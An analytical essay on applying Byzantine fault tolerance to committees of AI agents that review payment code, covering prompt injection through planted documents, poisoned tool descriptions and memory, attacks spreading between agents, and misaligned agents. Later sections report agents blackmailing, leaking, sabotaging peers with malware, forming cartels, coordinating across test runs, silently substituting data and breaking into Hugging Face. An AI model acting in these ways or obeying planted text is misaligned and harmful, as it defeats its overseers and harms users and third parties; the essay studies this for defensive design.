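He and Yu assume values for both numbers rather than measuring them. Their only figures are for an imaginary workload of 1,000 changes to cloud access permissions, half of them valid, with seven reviewers and f = 1. They set e = 5 and u = 2 for seven copies of one model, and e = 2 and u = 1 for a committee drawn from three model families. With these values, a quorum of five works for the mixed committee, but no quorum size works for the copies.

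In that example, u = 2, so the second condition requires a quorum of five while the third limits it to four. The committee of copies would fail even if its members never approved a bad change, so the example shows less about shared mistakes than it appears to.

To estimate e in practice, the payment company would have to show the whole committee many changes it already knows are bad and count the approvals for each. To estimate u, it would need changes it knows are good. Testing agents one at a time or in pairs is not enough. Suppose three reviewers each miss half of all bad changes, and each pair misses a quarter of them together. Each pair's errors look independent, yet the share that all three miss could be anything from zero to a quarter. It is a quarter if every bad change gets past either exactly one reviewer or all three, and zero if every bad change gets past either none of them or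 exactly two.

The limits e and u are also probabilistic. He and Yu define e so that the chance of exceeding it is at most a chosen value δ, and define u the same way with a value ε, so both limits hold together with a probability of at least 1 − δ − ε. Their strictest definition requires e to hold for every bad change in the workload at once, whereas their sample calculation only limits the share of bad changes that exceed it. With their 5% target, one bad change in twenty could receive more than e false endorsements, which is a weak guarantee for payment code.

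Much stricter targets need a lot of data. Even if none of 500 known bad changes attracts more than e false endorsements, the true rate of exceeding e could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The estimate also goes out of date, so He and Yu suggest that it typically expire after 30 days and that the operator withdraw it immediately if a model, a tool or a source of evidence changes.

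### How teams fail without an attacker

There is more evidence on how often whole teams fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular multi-agent systems with the help of six expert annotators and found that they failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. These rates are a poor guide to systems built in late 2026 because the models were of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, but the kinds of failure may persist even as the rates change.

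Cemri and colleagues identified 14 failure modes and sorted them into flaws in system design, "inter-agent misalignment" and weak verification. "Inter-agent misalignment" here means a breakdown in coordination, such as ignoring another agent's message, not an agent having an unwanted goal. Across 1,642 recorded runs, the most common failure was repeating a step the agent had already finished, which made up 15.7% of recorded failures. Agents acting against their own stated reasoning accounted for 13.2%, not recognising when to stop for 12.4%, and incorrect verification for 9.1%.

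In the payment network, a reviewer that repeats its tests until the deadline adds to u, and one that checks the billing code and wrongly passes it adds to e. The percentages cannot be converted into values of u and e because they come from teams that divided up a task, and the study did not count how many members wrongly approved the same item.

Most failures of this sort do not trigger an alarm. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, classed 75.17% of the failures in its experiments as silent errors of meaning, in which the run finished without an explicit system failure. The cause was also hard to find afterwards, because AI models acting as judges disagreed about it even when given the same final answer and the same correct solution. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs of security-focused tasks by seven agent frameworks,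 or about one run in six. It also traced how a security omission at one stage carried through to later stages.

This is partly because language models tend to fill gaps instead of reporting them. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) found four recurring failure patterns in 900 runs, including one in which a model that could not find a named item replaced it with a plausible alternative. Similarly, a payment reviewer that cannot find today's test results might use yesterday's without saying so.

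Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, calls such behaviour "fail-plausible" because the failure produces a convincing account that hides it. Wu studied a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs, which had silent failures despite 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks. The paper is a draft by one independent researcher about one system, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

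Agents can also fail to reach any decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification and then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

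Even with no saboteurs present, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, and most of the failures were timeouts or stalled discussions. Groups of four agents succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Of the two models tested, the one with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the one with 8 billion in 15.8%. Warning the larger model that saboteurs might be present reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

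Berdoz and colleagues tested two small models from one family, and stronger models may do better. The experiment also made the task harder than necessary, because the agents had to do by conversation what a few lines of ordinary code can do. The payment company can avoid much of this trouble by letting agents judge the change and having conventional software collect and count the votes.

### How one agent's mistake spreads

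A team's structure affects how much damage one faulty agent does. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They tested code generation, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. In some runs they rewrote an agent's instructions so that it kept doing its job but slipped in errors that were hard to notice. In others they altered its messages directly, by default corrupting a fifth of the lines or sentences.

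Performance fell by 23.7% on average in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat teams, where all the agents talk to one another. It fell by only 5.5% in hierarchical teams. Huang and colleagues attribute this smaller drop to a higher-level agent that can compare several answers to the same sub-task.

The advantage of hierarchical teams over flat ones is less certain than these averages suggest, though the weakness of linear teams is clearer. The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams under the two methods, which would put them about level with flat ones. The paper also tested only two systems of each type, so other differences between the systems could explain part of the result.

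These errors were deliberate, and some were designed to escape notice, so the experiment probably overstates the harm from ordinary accidents, but it still shows which mistakes get through. Semantic errors did more damage than syntax errors, which other agents or a compiler could catch. In three systems, corrupting 60% of the lines in a message did less harm than corrupting 40%, because other agents noticed the problem and asked for a correction. Occasionally the correction also fixed an existing bug.

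The agents also gave too much weight to descriptions of the code. In one case, a system spotted an error in uncommented code but missed it after Huang and colleagues added a comment saying that the bug had been corrected. A payment reviewer could make the same mistake if an engineer mistakenly noted that the refund problem was fixed.

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies. One instructed every agent to challenge the work it received, and the other added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In a three-agent coding team, rewriting one agent's instructions had reduced the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two remedies together raised it to 75.0%. This recovery suggests that the other agents could often recognise the errors once instructed to look for them. An inspector is less likely to catch a mistake that it would have made itself.

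## Hijacked agents: failures chosen by an outside attacker

An accidental fault can occur in any agent, usually during an unimportant review. But an attacker who wants a fraudulent payment change to go live can study the seven agents beforehand, choose which ones to take over, and act only when that change comes up for review. The Byzantine model covers such an attack, provided that the attacker controls no more than two of the seven agents.

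### How an outsider takes over an agent

Most ways of hijacking an agent exploit its failure to separate instructions from the text it is working on. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and attributes every tool-based attack they document to this failure. The agents use text from tools in their planning without marking it as untrusted. "Tools" here include any program that fetches a file or a web page.

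The simplest route for an attacker is therefore to place text where an agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a software library's documentation. Chu cites tests of commercial coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, in which such attacks succeeded 50% to 80% of the time. Text planted in project files could make Copilot run the attacker's commands.

An agent with long-term memory may also save planted text as a fact and act on it much later. In a hypothetical case from Chu, a customer-support agent summarises an attached document into its memory, and six weeks later that memory leads it to approve a fraudulent refund. The logs show only a routine ticket and a routine refund. Chu also cites a 2025 attack that used only ordinary queries to plant entries in an agent's memory. It had a 98.2% success rate at getting entries stored, but the agent will not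 necessarily act on them.

A malicious supplier can also attack an agent through its tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. The agent loads each tool's written description when it starts up, so the supplier can hide instructions there that reach the agent before any user does. According to Chu, one preprint found hidden instructions in 5% of the tool servers it examined, and a later study identified 47 malicious servers on public registries.

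An attacker can also reach an agent through messages from other agents. In many teams, members carry out the lead agent's instructions without checking them, so an attacker who hijacks the lead can steer the other members through its normal messages.

Finally, an attacker who steals C's credentials can send votes in C's name without fooling C, which goes on working normally. The preprint that Chu cites found that 43% of tool servers had login flaws that let an outsider reuse someone else's access token.

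In all these cases, the other six agents receive votes with valid signatures. A hijacked C still has its own key, and the software around it signs whatever verdict the model produces. The signature proves that C's key signed this exact message, but not that C based its verdict on the payment code. Chu notes that signing messages prevents impersonation but does not protect against well-formed messages from an agent that an attacker already controls. If the attacker has copied the key, signing does not prevent impersonation either.

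### An attacker who waits and chooses

A static adversary has to pick its victims before the protocol starts, while an adaptive adversary can pick them as the protocol runs, after seeing who holds which role and what the members have sent.

An adaptive adversary does not by itself defeat Castro and Liskov's protocol, because any two quorums share an honest agent whichever two members the attacker picks. But other designs depend on the attacker not knowing whom to target. Suppose the payment company saves money by drawing three of its seven agents at random for each change and letting the majority decide. If the attacker must capture two agents before the draw, there is only a one in seven chance that both will be on the panel, but an attacker who can wait for the draw can capture two panel members and control the decision every time.

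Some members are also more useful to an attacker than others. A captured coordinator cannot make honest agents record different outcomes, but it can delay a decision until the others replace it. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) simulated two designs that use a coordinator and found that the time to reach a decision grew almost linearly with the number of malicious coordinators. Their own design has no coordinator and took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were malicious. The simulation assumed the worst case, in which malicious coordinators serve one after another. Such a run would rarely happen by chance, but an adaptive attacker would try to arrange it.

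### Random teammates and worst-case teammates

The Byzantine theorems give the same guarantee whether two faulty agents behave randomly or follow the most harmful plan available. In a system without such a guarantee, the planned behavior can do much more harm than the random behavior. The clearest measurements of this difference come from cooperative reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Most of these experiments use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one unit.

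In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) took over one unit in a team of five and played 500 games for each kind of behaviour. The team won 99.8% of its games when all five units played normally, 3.4% when one acted at random, and none when that unit followed a policy the researchers had trained to make the team lose.

Random behaviour was therefore almost as damaging as sabotage in this experiment. The team had no spare units, so losing the help of one was nearly enough to lose the battle. But the trained saboteur behaved differently. It left its team at the start, hid until the others were almost beaten, and then walked towards the enemy, sometimes luring teammates along.

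Lin and colleagues caused similar behaviour without controlling the unit directly, by altering the numbers that described its surroundings. The unit's team again won no games. This resembles C reading a planted document, because the agent's software is intact and only its input is false. However, their method needed access to the agent's internal parameters, which an outside attacker may not have.

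Later studies show how a saboteur can exploit its teammates' trust. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a trained saboteur stayed behind while its teammates fought, but its movements still influenced their decisions and led to their defeat. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) tested teammates that acted at random, representing hardware or software failures, separately from teammates trained to do the most harm. In one game, the trained adversary moved away from the battle and drew two teammates after it, leaving one unit to face three opponents. In another, it advanced as if to help, so two damaged teammates fell back and exposed a third. A teammate acting at random might make the same moves, but it would seldom make them at the moment when they cause such harm.

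Researchers then gave the attacker more choice over targets and timing. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) targeted the most critical agents in the team. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced an attack that disrupts one agent and then, for the next few steps, the teammates that would adjust their behaviour most in response. The attack starts when a planning model predicts it will do the most damage. The table gives average win rates on six maps for teams trained in three ways.

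| How the team trained | No attack | Random attacks | Learned attacks on single agents | Coordinated, timed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Against random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| Against coordinated, timed attacks | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Random attacks lowered the ordinary team's performance by about 20 percentage points, and coordinated attacks lowered it by about 59. Part of that gap could reflect how many agents each method disrupted. But in a separate comparison with the same total number of attacks, attacks at chosen moments still did more harm than attacks at random moments. On one of the six maps, the learned attacks on single agents did more damage than the coordinated attack.

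The training results matter more to network designers. Teams that had practised only against random attacks lost more than a third of their games to coordinated ones, while teams that had practised against coordinated attacks coped well with both. So a payment company that tests its network by switching agents off or feeding them random errors would learn little about how well it can withstand an attacker.

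Attacks on a single agent have also improved. The attack in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disrupted one unit on the map that Lin and colleagues used, and it reduced the team's reward by more than an earlier method designed for cooperative teams did. All of these experiments used small game-playing programs, so their percentages do not apply to language-model agents.

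### One input that reaches all seven agents

All seven payment reviewers have to read the change under review, including its comments and documentation. The easiest way for an attacker to reach all of these agents at once is therefore to plant one passage in the change, rather than break into each agent separately.

Suppose a planted passage fools each agent half the time, independently of the others. The chance that it fools at least three of the seven, exceeding the network's fault bound of two, is 77%. If it fools each agent only a tenth of the time, the chance falls to 2.6%, but an attacker who can submit thirty different changes then has a 54% chance of exceeding the bound at least once. Agents that run the same model are likely to be fooled by the same passage, so assuming independence understates the company's risk.

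*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how often such attacks succeed against whole teams of agents. It covers five settings (education, finance, healthcare, law and news), each with a team of four specialised agents. It has 50 test cases for each of six kinds of attack, plus 100 harmless tasks. A language model judged the results, alongside automatic checks on which tools the agents had used.

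The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when the teams ran on the AutoGen framework. Each figure is an average of the published scores for ten models. In one arrangement a coordinator assigned the work, in another the agents took turns in a fixed order, and in the third each agent chose who went next.

| Attack | Coordinator | Fixed order | Agents choose who is next |
|---|---|---|---|
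| Malicious instruction added to the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Request falsely attributed to someone in authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Instructions planted in material the agents retrieve | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent told to produce wrong or disruptive output | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Several agents told to collude | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Agents told to contradict one another | 10% | 23% | 14% |

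Planted instructions are the closest match to the payment example. Teams with a coordinator resisted them best, though Kavathekar and colleagues point out that the coordinator is also a single point of failure. Closed commercial models did better than open ones; with a coordinator, these attacks succeeded in 15.6% of cases for closed models and 39.2% for open ones. The models tested are from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 generation, so newer ones may resist better.

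The low scores for collusion understate the danger to a company. Kavathekar and colleagues note that in several cases one colluding agent completed its malicious task and the other failed, which lowered the score even though the attack had partly succeeded.

TAMAS also uses "Byzantine agent" more narrowly than distributed computing does, to mean an agent that disrupts the team with inconsistent or nonsensical output. Kavathekar and colleagues expect such disruption to be easier to detect than persuasion. An agent that lies carefully and at the right moment would also be Byzantine in the usual sense, but TAMAS's score for Byzantine agents provides little information about that kind of agent.

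Agents sometimes carried out an attack even after recognising it. In one run, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious, then deleted them anyway.

TAMAS records whether an attack achieved its aim, but not how many of the four agents the attacker steered, so its success rates cannot provide a fault bound. To justify f = 2 against planted text, the payment company would need to show the same passages to all seven of its agents and count how many obey.

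### Captured agents that capture others

An attacker may also need to reach only one agent, if that agent passes the attack on. Suppose only D opens the poisoned documentation, which tells it to repeat the planted instructions in its review comments. E and F read those comments, obey the instructions and repeat them. If each captured agent captures one more in every round of comments, four agents are captured after two rounds, which is more than the network's fault bound allows.

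Chu describes several experiments of this kind. In one, an attacker showed a doctored image to a single agent, and repeated relaying spread its effect to more than a million others. A population that size exists only in simulation, and a network of seven gives an attack far fewer chances to spread. Other experiments passed malicious instructions between text-based agents, either in the reasoning they shared or in structured data fields. The attacker didn't need access to the channels between agents in any of these experiments, because each captured agent relayed the attack in properly authenticated messages.

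A 2026 study that Chu cites measured a related form of spread through shared context. A malicious tool altered the results an agent received from other, uncompromised tools, and 75% of the setups tested were vulnerable. An attack can therefore spread from one tool to an agent's other sources of information, but the study did not measure how often one agent takes over another. Such measurements are still scarce. Chu found that only 6.3% of the research surveyed covered long-running attacks on multi-agent coordination, the surrounding software ecosystem and governance, and that no benchmark tested attacks that persist from one session to the next.

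An adversary can also spread its influence through honest agents that follow their rules correctly. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) analyses agents that learn by sharing information with their neighbours and moving towards agreement. If one adversary ignores what the others send but keeps sending its own signals, the whole network ends up pursuing the adversary's objective. Payment reviewers that revise their votes to agree with their colleagues could be vulnerable in the same way to a single agent that never changes its vote.

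### Moving attackers and scheduled restarts

In a network that runs for months, an attacker can also accumulate agents. One who captures an agent a week controls three after three weeks, unless someone removes the attacker from the earlier ones. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) studies a mobile adversary, which moves from machine to machine and may eventually have controlled every one of them, but controls only a limited number at any one time. A system can survive such an adversary if it cleans its machines as fast as the adversary infects them.

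*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) describes a working system based on this idea. Proactive recovery means restarting every member on a schedule, even if nobody suspects that it is faulty. A timer forces the restart, so an attacker who controls the member cannot block it. The member then loads a clean copy of its program, replaces the keys it shares with other members, and checks its data against theirs. The network can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as no more than f members are faulty within any one window of time. The length of that window depends on how often members restart and change keys.

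Suppose an attacker can capture one agent in the payment network every four hours, starting at midnight. Without any restarts, the attacker would hold two agents at 4 a.m. and three at 8 a.m. Since f = 2, the company has to clean the first agent by 8 a.m. It does not know which agents the attacker holds, and a clever attacker will always target one that has just restarted, so every agent needs a restart at least every eight hours. More generally, the time from the end of one restart to the start of the next, plus the time a restart takes, can be at most f times the interval between captures. If a restart takes 15 minutes, the company should begin each agent's next restart within seven hours and 45 minutes of finishing the last one.

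Restarting all seven agents at once would stop the network, so the company would restart one roughly every 69 minutes. But if the attacker controls two agents and keeps them silent while a third restarts, only four remain, fewer than the quorum of five, and decisions have to wait until the restart finishes. Nine agents with a quorum of six would avoid the delay, because six honest agents would still be available.

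The restart schedule fails if the poisoned input is still there after a restart. The eight-hour figure is based on the attacker needing four hours of work for each new capture. But if the attack comes from a library's documentation, every agent that opens it after a restart may be captured again within minutes, with no further effort by the attacker. A poisoned tool description captures the agent again at each restart, because the agent loads the description as it starts up, so more frequent restarts would make no difference.

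Copying data from other members can also bring the problem back. If the seven agents share a memory and have all accepted a planted entry, a restarted agent will restore the entry when it compares its memory with theirs. Scheduled restarts work best against attacks that are hard to repeat, such as a break-in through a password the company has since changed. If the attack uses planted text, the company also has to find and remove the source.

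### Do Byzantine guarantees apply to language-model agents?

Chu claims that these problems make classical Byzantine guarantees "inapplicable to LLM-based agent networks". Chu argues that the guarantees assume deterministic, verifiable behaviour and a fixed, known number of faulty members. Language-model agents, however, behave randomly and their reasoning is hard to inspect, while faults emerge gradually and infections spread. If Chu is right, the payment company has little reason to run a Byzantine protocol.

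Chu's objection about randomness is only partly right. Castro and Liskov do require the replicated program to be deterministic, so the same inputs must always produce the same result. In the payment network, however, that program is the ordinary software that counts votes and records outcomes. A model's verdict is an input to it, and the protocol accepts any input as long as an honest agent sends the same signed vote to everyone. The objection is stronger when a system compares the agents' full answers and treats differences as faults, because two honest reviewers may describe the same bug in different words.

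Byzantine protocols also do not need to verify how a member reached its vote or detect when it turns bad. Their guarantees hold no matter which members are lying, so they tolerate a member that goes wrong gradually just as well as one that fails suddenly.

Chu also credits Jo and Park with proving that no classical protocol solves the problem of random outputs, but their paper contains no such proof. It adapts Byzantine methods to language-model agents. In their design, some agents answer a question and others score the answers. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores, which a minority of extreme values cannot move very far. The design assumes known limits on message delays and an honest majority in each group.

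Jo and Park tested the design with eight honest scoring agents and a growing number of malicious ones, which gave full marks to a malicious answer and none to honest answers. The system still chose the correct answer with six malicious scorers but failed with seven. The test used a single question, and the malicious answer contained an obvious advertisement, so the result gives little idea of how the design would handle subtler lies. Jo and Park also warn that malicious scorers gain influence when the honest ones disagree widely. Still, the experiment shows that Byzantine methods can work with language-model agents under the conditions tested.

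Chu's strongest point is that a planted passage or a spreading infection can push the number of faulty members past f in a single review. The theorems' guarantee holds only while that number is at most f. But "inapplicable" is too strong, because the same protocol still protects the network when one key is stolen or only one agent reads a poisoned page. The company can defend f = 2 for attacks like those, but it has no good argument for f = 2 when all seven agents read the same untrusted text.

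## Misaligned agents: failures that follow from the agent's own goals

The payment reviewers can also approve a bad change when nobody has attacked them. If training has given C the goal of getting changes live, that goal rarely matters, because good code should go live anyway. But when the code is bad, the goal gives C a reason to approve it.

C can approve bad code without breaking any protocol rule. The protocol requires C to sign one vote before the deadline and send the same vote to every recipient, and an approval of bad code satisfies this. Breaking the rules would be riskier for C. If it signed "approve" to A and "reject" to B, the two messages together would prove it faulty, whereas a wrong approval looks like an honest mistake. Until a bad change comes up, the fault stays dormant and C's record is as good as any honest agent's.

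### Stable goals and goals that depend on the situation

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson distinguishes context-independent goals from context-dependent ones. An agent with a context-independent goal pursues the same unwanted aim, coherently and covertly, across many settings. An agent with a context-dependent goal behaves well until something in its situation, perhaps a task it cannot complete, changes what it is trying to achieve.

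The difference affects how a designer counts faulty members. If C and D have a stable hidden goal, the payment network has two misaligned members every day, including the days when they vote correctly. If all seven agents behave well except when a deadline is close and the tests will not run, the number is zero on most days but may be seven on the day of an urgent release, which an average over many reviews would not show.

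A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Anderson argues that a safety case fails if it relies only on evidence that current models lack coherent goals across contexts, because many copies can become misaligned at once without any of them having planned it. He thinks AI companies and outside evaluators underestimate such correlated failures, though he considers them less risky than agents that coordinate from the start.

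### Counting misaligned agents as Byzantine

The simplest way to fit a misaligned agent into a fault model is to treat it as Byzantine, which requires no knowledge of its goal. A network of seven agents with a quorum of five can tolerate two such agents, whatever their goals.

The protocol adds a lot of overhead to protect the network against conflicting votes and silence, but an agent like C never sends conflicting votes and never goes silent. C does harm by sending the same wrong vote to everyone, which the protocol doesn't guarantee protection against. That protection has to come from the deployment server's requirement of five approving reviews and from the honest agents' judgement.

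Several researchers have tried to do better by assuming something about what faulty members want.

### Members with known preferences

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, studied services that have no central control, such as a group of students who back up their files on one another's computers. Every student has a reason to store less than promised, so it is unrealistic to assume that only a third of them will deviate. The BAR model therefore sorts members into three classes. Byzantine members may do anything. Altruistic members follow the protocol even when it is against their interests. Rational members deviate only if they gain from it according to a known utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a net value.

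If the designer knows that function, the protocol can make honesty the best choice. Members refuse service to anyone who fails to send an expected message. They can impose extra work, which Aiyer and colleagues call penance, on anyone who replies late. Where a member may choose between two messages, the protocol ensures that sending the wrong one takes at least as many resources as sending the right one. The backup service works even with no altruistic members, as long as at most (n − 2)/3 of the n members are Byzantine. A network of seven can therefore work with one Byzantine member and six selfish ones.

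The BAR model classes a member that pursues an unknown utility function as Byzantine rather than rational, and C may be such a member. The payment company knows only what the developers rewarded, and training may have given C a somewhat different goal. If the company knew that C wanted credit for fast approvals, it could deduct credit whenever it had to reverse a change that C approved. The model's costs are also things like bandwidth, storage and fines, and an AI agent may be indifferent to all of them.

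Collusion is another obstacle, because Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational members do not collude and count those that do as Byzantine. If C and D collude, the network has two Byzantine members but can tolerate only one.

In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern defined a kind of equilibrium that accounts for coalitions. A plan of behaviour is a (k,t)-robust equilibrium if no coalition of up to k members can gain by departing from it, even when up to t others behave arbitrarily, and if those t cannot make the remaining members worse off. With k = 2 and t = 1, for example, C and D would gain nothing by conspiring, whatever a broken E did. To check that a plan meets this definition, however, the designer has to know what each member would count as a gain or a loss.

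### Members that corrupt decisions but keep the network running

A designer who doesn't know an agent's full utility function may still know something useful about its goals. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) introduced alive-but-corrupt members, which do whatever they can to break safety but help the network reach decisions if they can't. The argument comes from blockchains, where an attacker can profit by spending the same money twice but usually earns nothing by stopping the system, and may even collect fees for keeping it running.

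Such a member counts as Byzantine in the proof of safety and as honest in the proof of liveness. This changes the arithmetic. Suppose a network has n members, of which B are Byzantine and P are alive-but-corrupt, and each decision needs q votes:

- Any two quorums share at least 2q − n members. Safety requires an honest one among them, so 2q − n must exceed B + P.
- Only the Byzantine members may refuse to vote, so liveness requires q ≤ n − B.
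- The two conditions can hold together only if n > 3B + P.

Seven agents with a quorum of six can therefore tolerate one Byzantine and three alive-but-corrupt members. No two honest agents record different outcomes, even though more than half of the network is corrupt. This does not contradict the classical limit, because Byzantine members still make up less than a third of the network.

Malkhi and colleagues also let each client of the network choose how many faults to assume. A client might wait for more votes before accepting a $1 million payment than before accepting a $5 one, because the larger sum gives more members a reason to collude. *Orcaella* (2026) describes a protocol that uses the same idea. It offers clients a slower path that takes two more message delays but tolerates additional alive-but-corrupt members.

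The alive-but-corrupt assumption looks reasonable for C, which wants changes to go live. It would be wrong for an agent that learned to reject everything because its developers had punished every faulty approval so heavily. *Mixed Fault Tolerance Protocols with Trusted Execution Environment* (2022) links the assumption to a wider approach in which an adversary misbehaves only for economic gain. There is less reason to expect an agent to limit itself in this way when nobody chose its goal.

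Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *Basilic*, object that alive-but-corrupt members attack only when their coalition is large enough to succeed, which is impossible to predict in a blockchain. They define deceitful members instead, which send conflicting messages and may keep trying even when they fail. Their benign members never send conflicting messages but may crash or send useless ones. With t Byzantine, d deceitful and q benign members (q here is not the quorum), consensus under partial synchrony is possible exactly when

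n > 3t + d + 2q.

One Byzantine and two deceitful members require more than 3 + 2 = 5 members in total, so six are enough. A designer who counted all three as Byzantine would need ten.

The reduction comes from signatures, because honest members store and compare the signed messages they receive. Two conflicting messages from one sender prove fraud, so the honest members exclude the sender and continue. A deceitful member therefore can't block a decision forever. Only members that withhold usable messages can, so the voting threshold has to allow for Byzantine and benign members but not for deceitful ones. In the six-member example, that threshold is five votes.

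Neither model helps much with C's wrong approval. C sends everyone the same vote, so there are no conflicting messages to compare, and C counts as non-faulty under Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's definitions. They remark that each correct member can check validity for itself, but "validity" here means that a unanimous vote decides the outcome, not that the payment code works.

The quorum conditions of He and Yu, which count false endorsements separately from Byzantine votes, fit C better. Suppose C and D are misaligned but compliant, and up to two of the other agents might honestly approve the same bad change. If C and D count as Byzantine, then f = 2 and e = 2, and a quorum of five works only if every honest vote is usable. If they count as false endorsers, then f = 0 and e = 4, and a quorum of five still works when two votes are unusable. The second calculation assumes that C and D never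 lie about their votes or block a good change, and the company would have to know their goals quite well to rely on that assumption.

| How the designer classes misaligned agents | What seven agents can tolerate | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine | 2 Byzantine | Only how many there are |
| Rational | 1 Byzantine, 6 rational | What they value, and that they do not collude |
| Alive-but-corrupt | 1 Byzantine, 3 alive-but-corrupt | That they never block decisions when an attack cannot succeed |
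| Deceitful | 1 Byzantine, 3 deceitful | That they deviate only by sending conflicting messages |
| Compliant but wrong | 4 false endorsers, 2 unusable votes | That they follow every protocol rule and never block good changes |

The last row limits the approval of bad changes, whereas the others concern only agreement and liveness.

### One goal shared by every member

These calculations assume that some members are honest. If seven copies of one model share C's goal, then f = n = 7, and no fault-tolerance theorem applies. The protocol still runs without errors, and the copies reach a decision quickly because none of them objects.

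A context-dependent goal can take the network from f = 0 to f = 7 between one review and the next. The designer must therefore choose a bound for the worst situation the network will meet, and the claim "at most two of our agents are misaligned" is incomplete without the conditions under which it holds. Copies with different roles or different information may not all misbehave at the same time, but finding out how many do requires experiments.

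### What tests of misaligned agents have found

In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies, gave them ordinary business goals, and then threatened to replace them or changed the company's goals to conflict with theirs. Models from every developer sometimes responded with harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking documents. The scenarios were artificial and left the models few other options. They also tested one agent at a time, so a designer cannot use the results to estimate how many agents on a team would act harmfully in the same review.

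Anderson describes a more recent Anthropic experiment that placed several Claude agents in one shared codebase with slightly different goals, such as converting the code to different programming languages. The agents tried to stop one another and shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". Each agent was pursuing the goal it had received, but the conflict between their instructions was enough to make them go further than anyone had intended.

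Training can create the same kind of problem. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition between agents. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and to training that made the model resistant to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8. This is fairly good evidence that the training was the cause, and every copy of a model shares the same training. Designers may also face a trade-off, since training an agent to withstand hijacking may make it more aggressive towards its peers.

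The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced further findings in August 2026. According to Anderson, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model attempted a real attack during cybersecurity testing by pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. They also coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

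Seven test runs provide seven independent observations for estimating a failure rate only if the agents can't communicate with each other. If they can, a payment company that tests its reviewers in parallel may be measuring one group decision seven times. Anderson's summary shows that such contact occurs, but not how many of the AISI's test runs it affected.

### The Hugging Face attack

The largest body of evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking others without authorisation. OpenAI let two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises examining the agents' records.

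The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, and without the system prompts and automatic review of risky actions that it uses in its products. Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than customers can buy.

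Anderson summarises these conditions as reduced refusals and deliberately disabled monitoring, but some monitoring stayed on. OpenAI's security tools raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using a shared software repository as a message board, and decided that the evaluation could continue. Agents had gained administrator access to the repository on 26 June, but staff discovered this only after the repository stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI then replaced the repository, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

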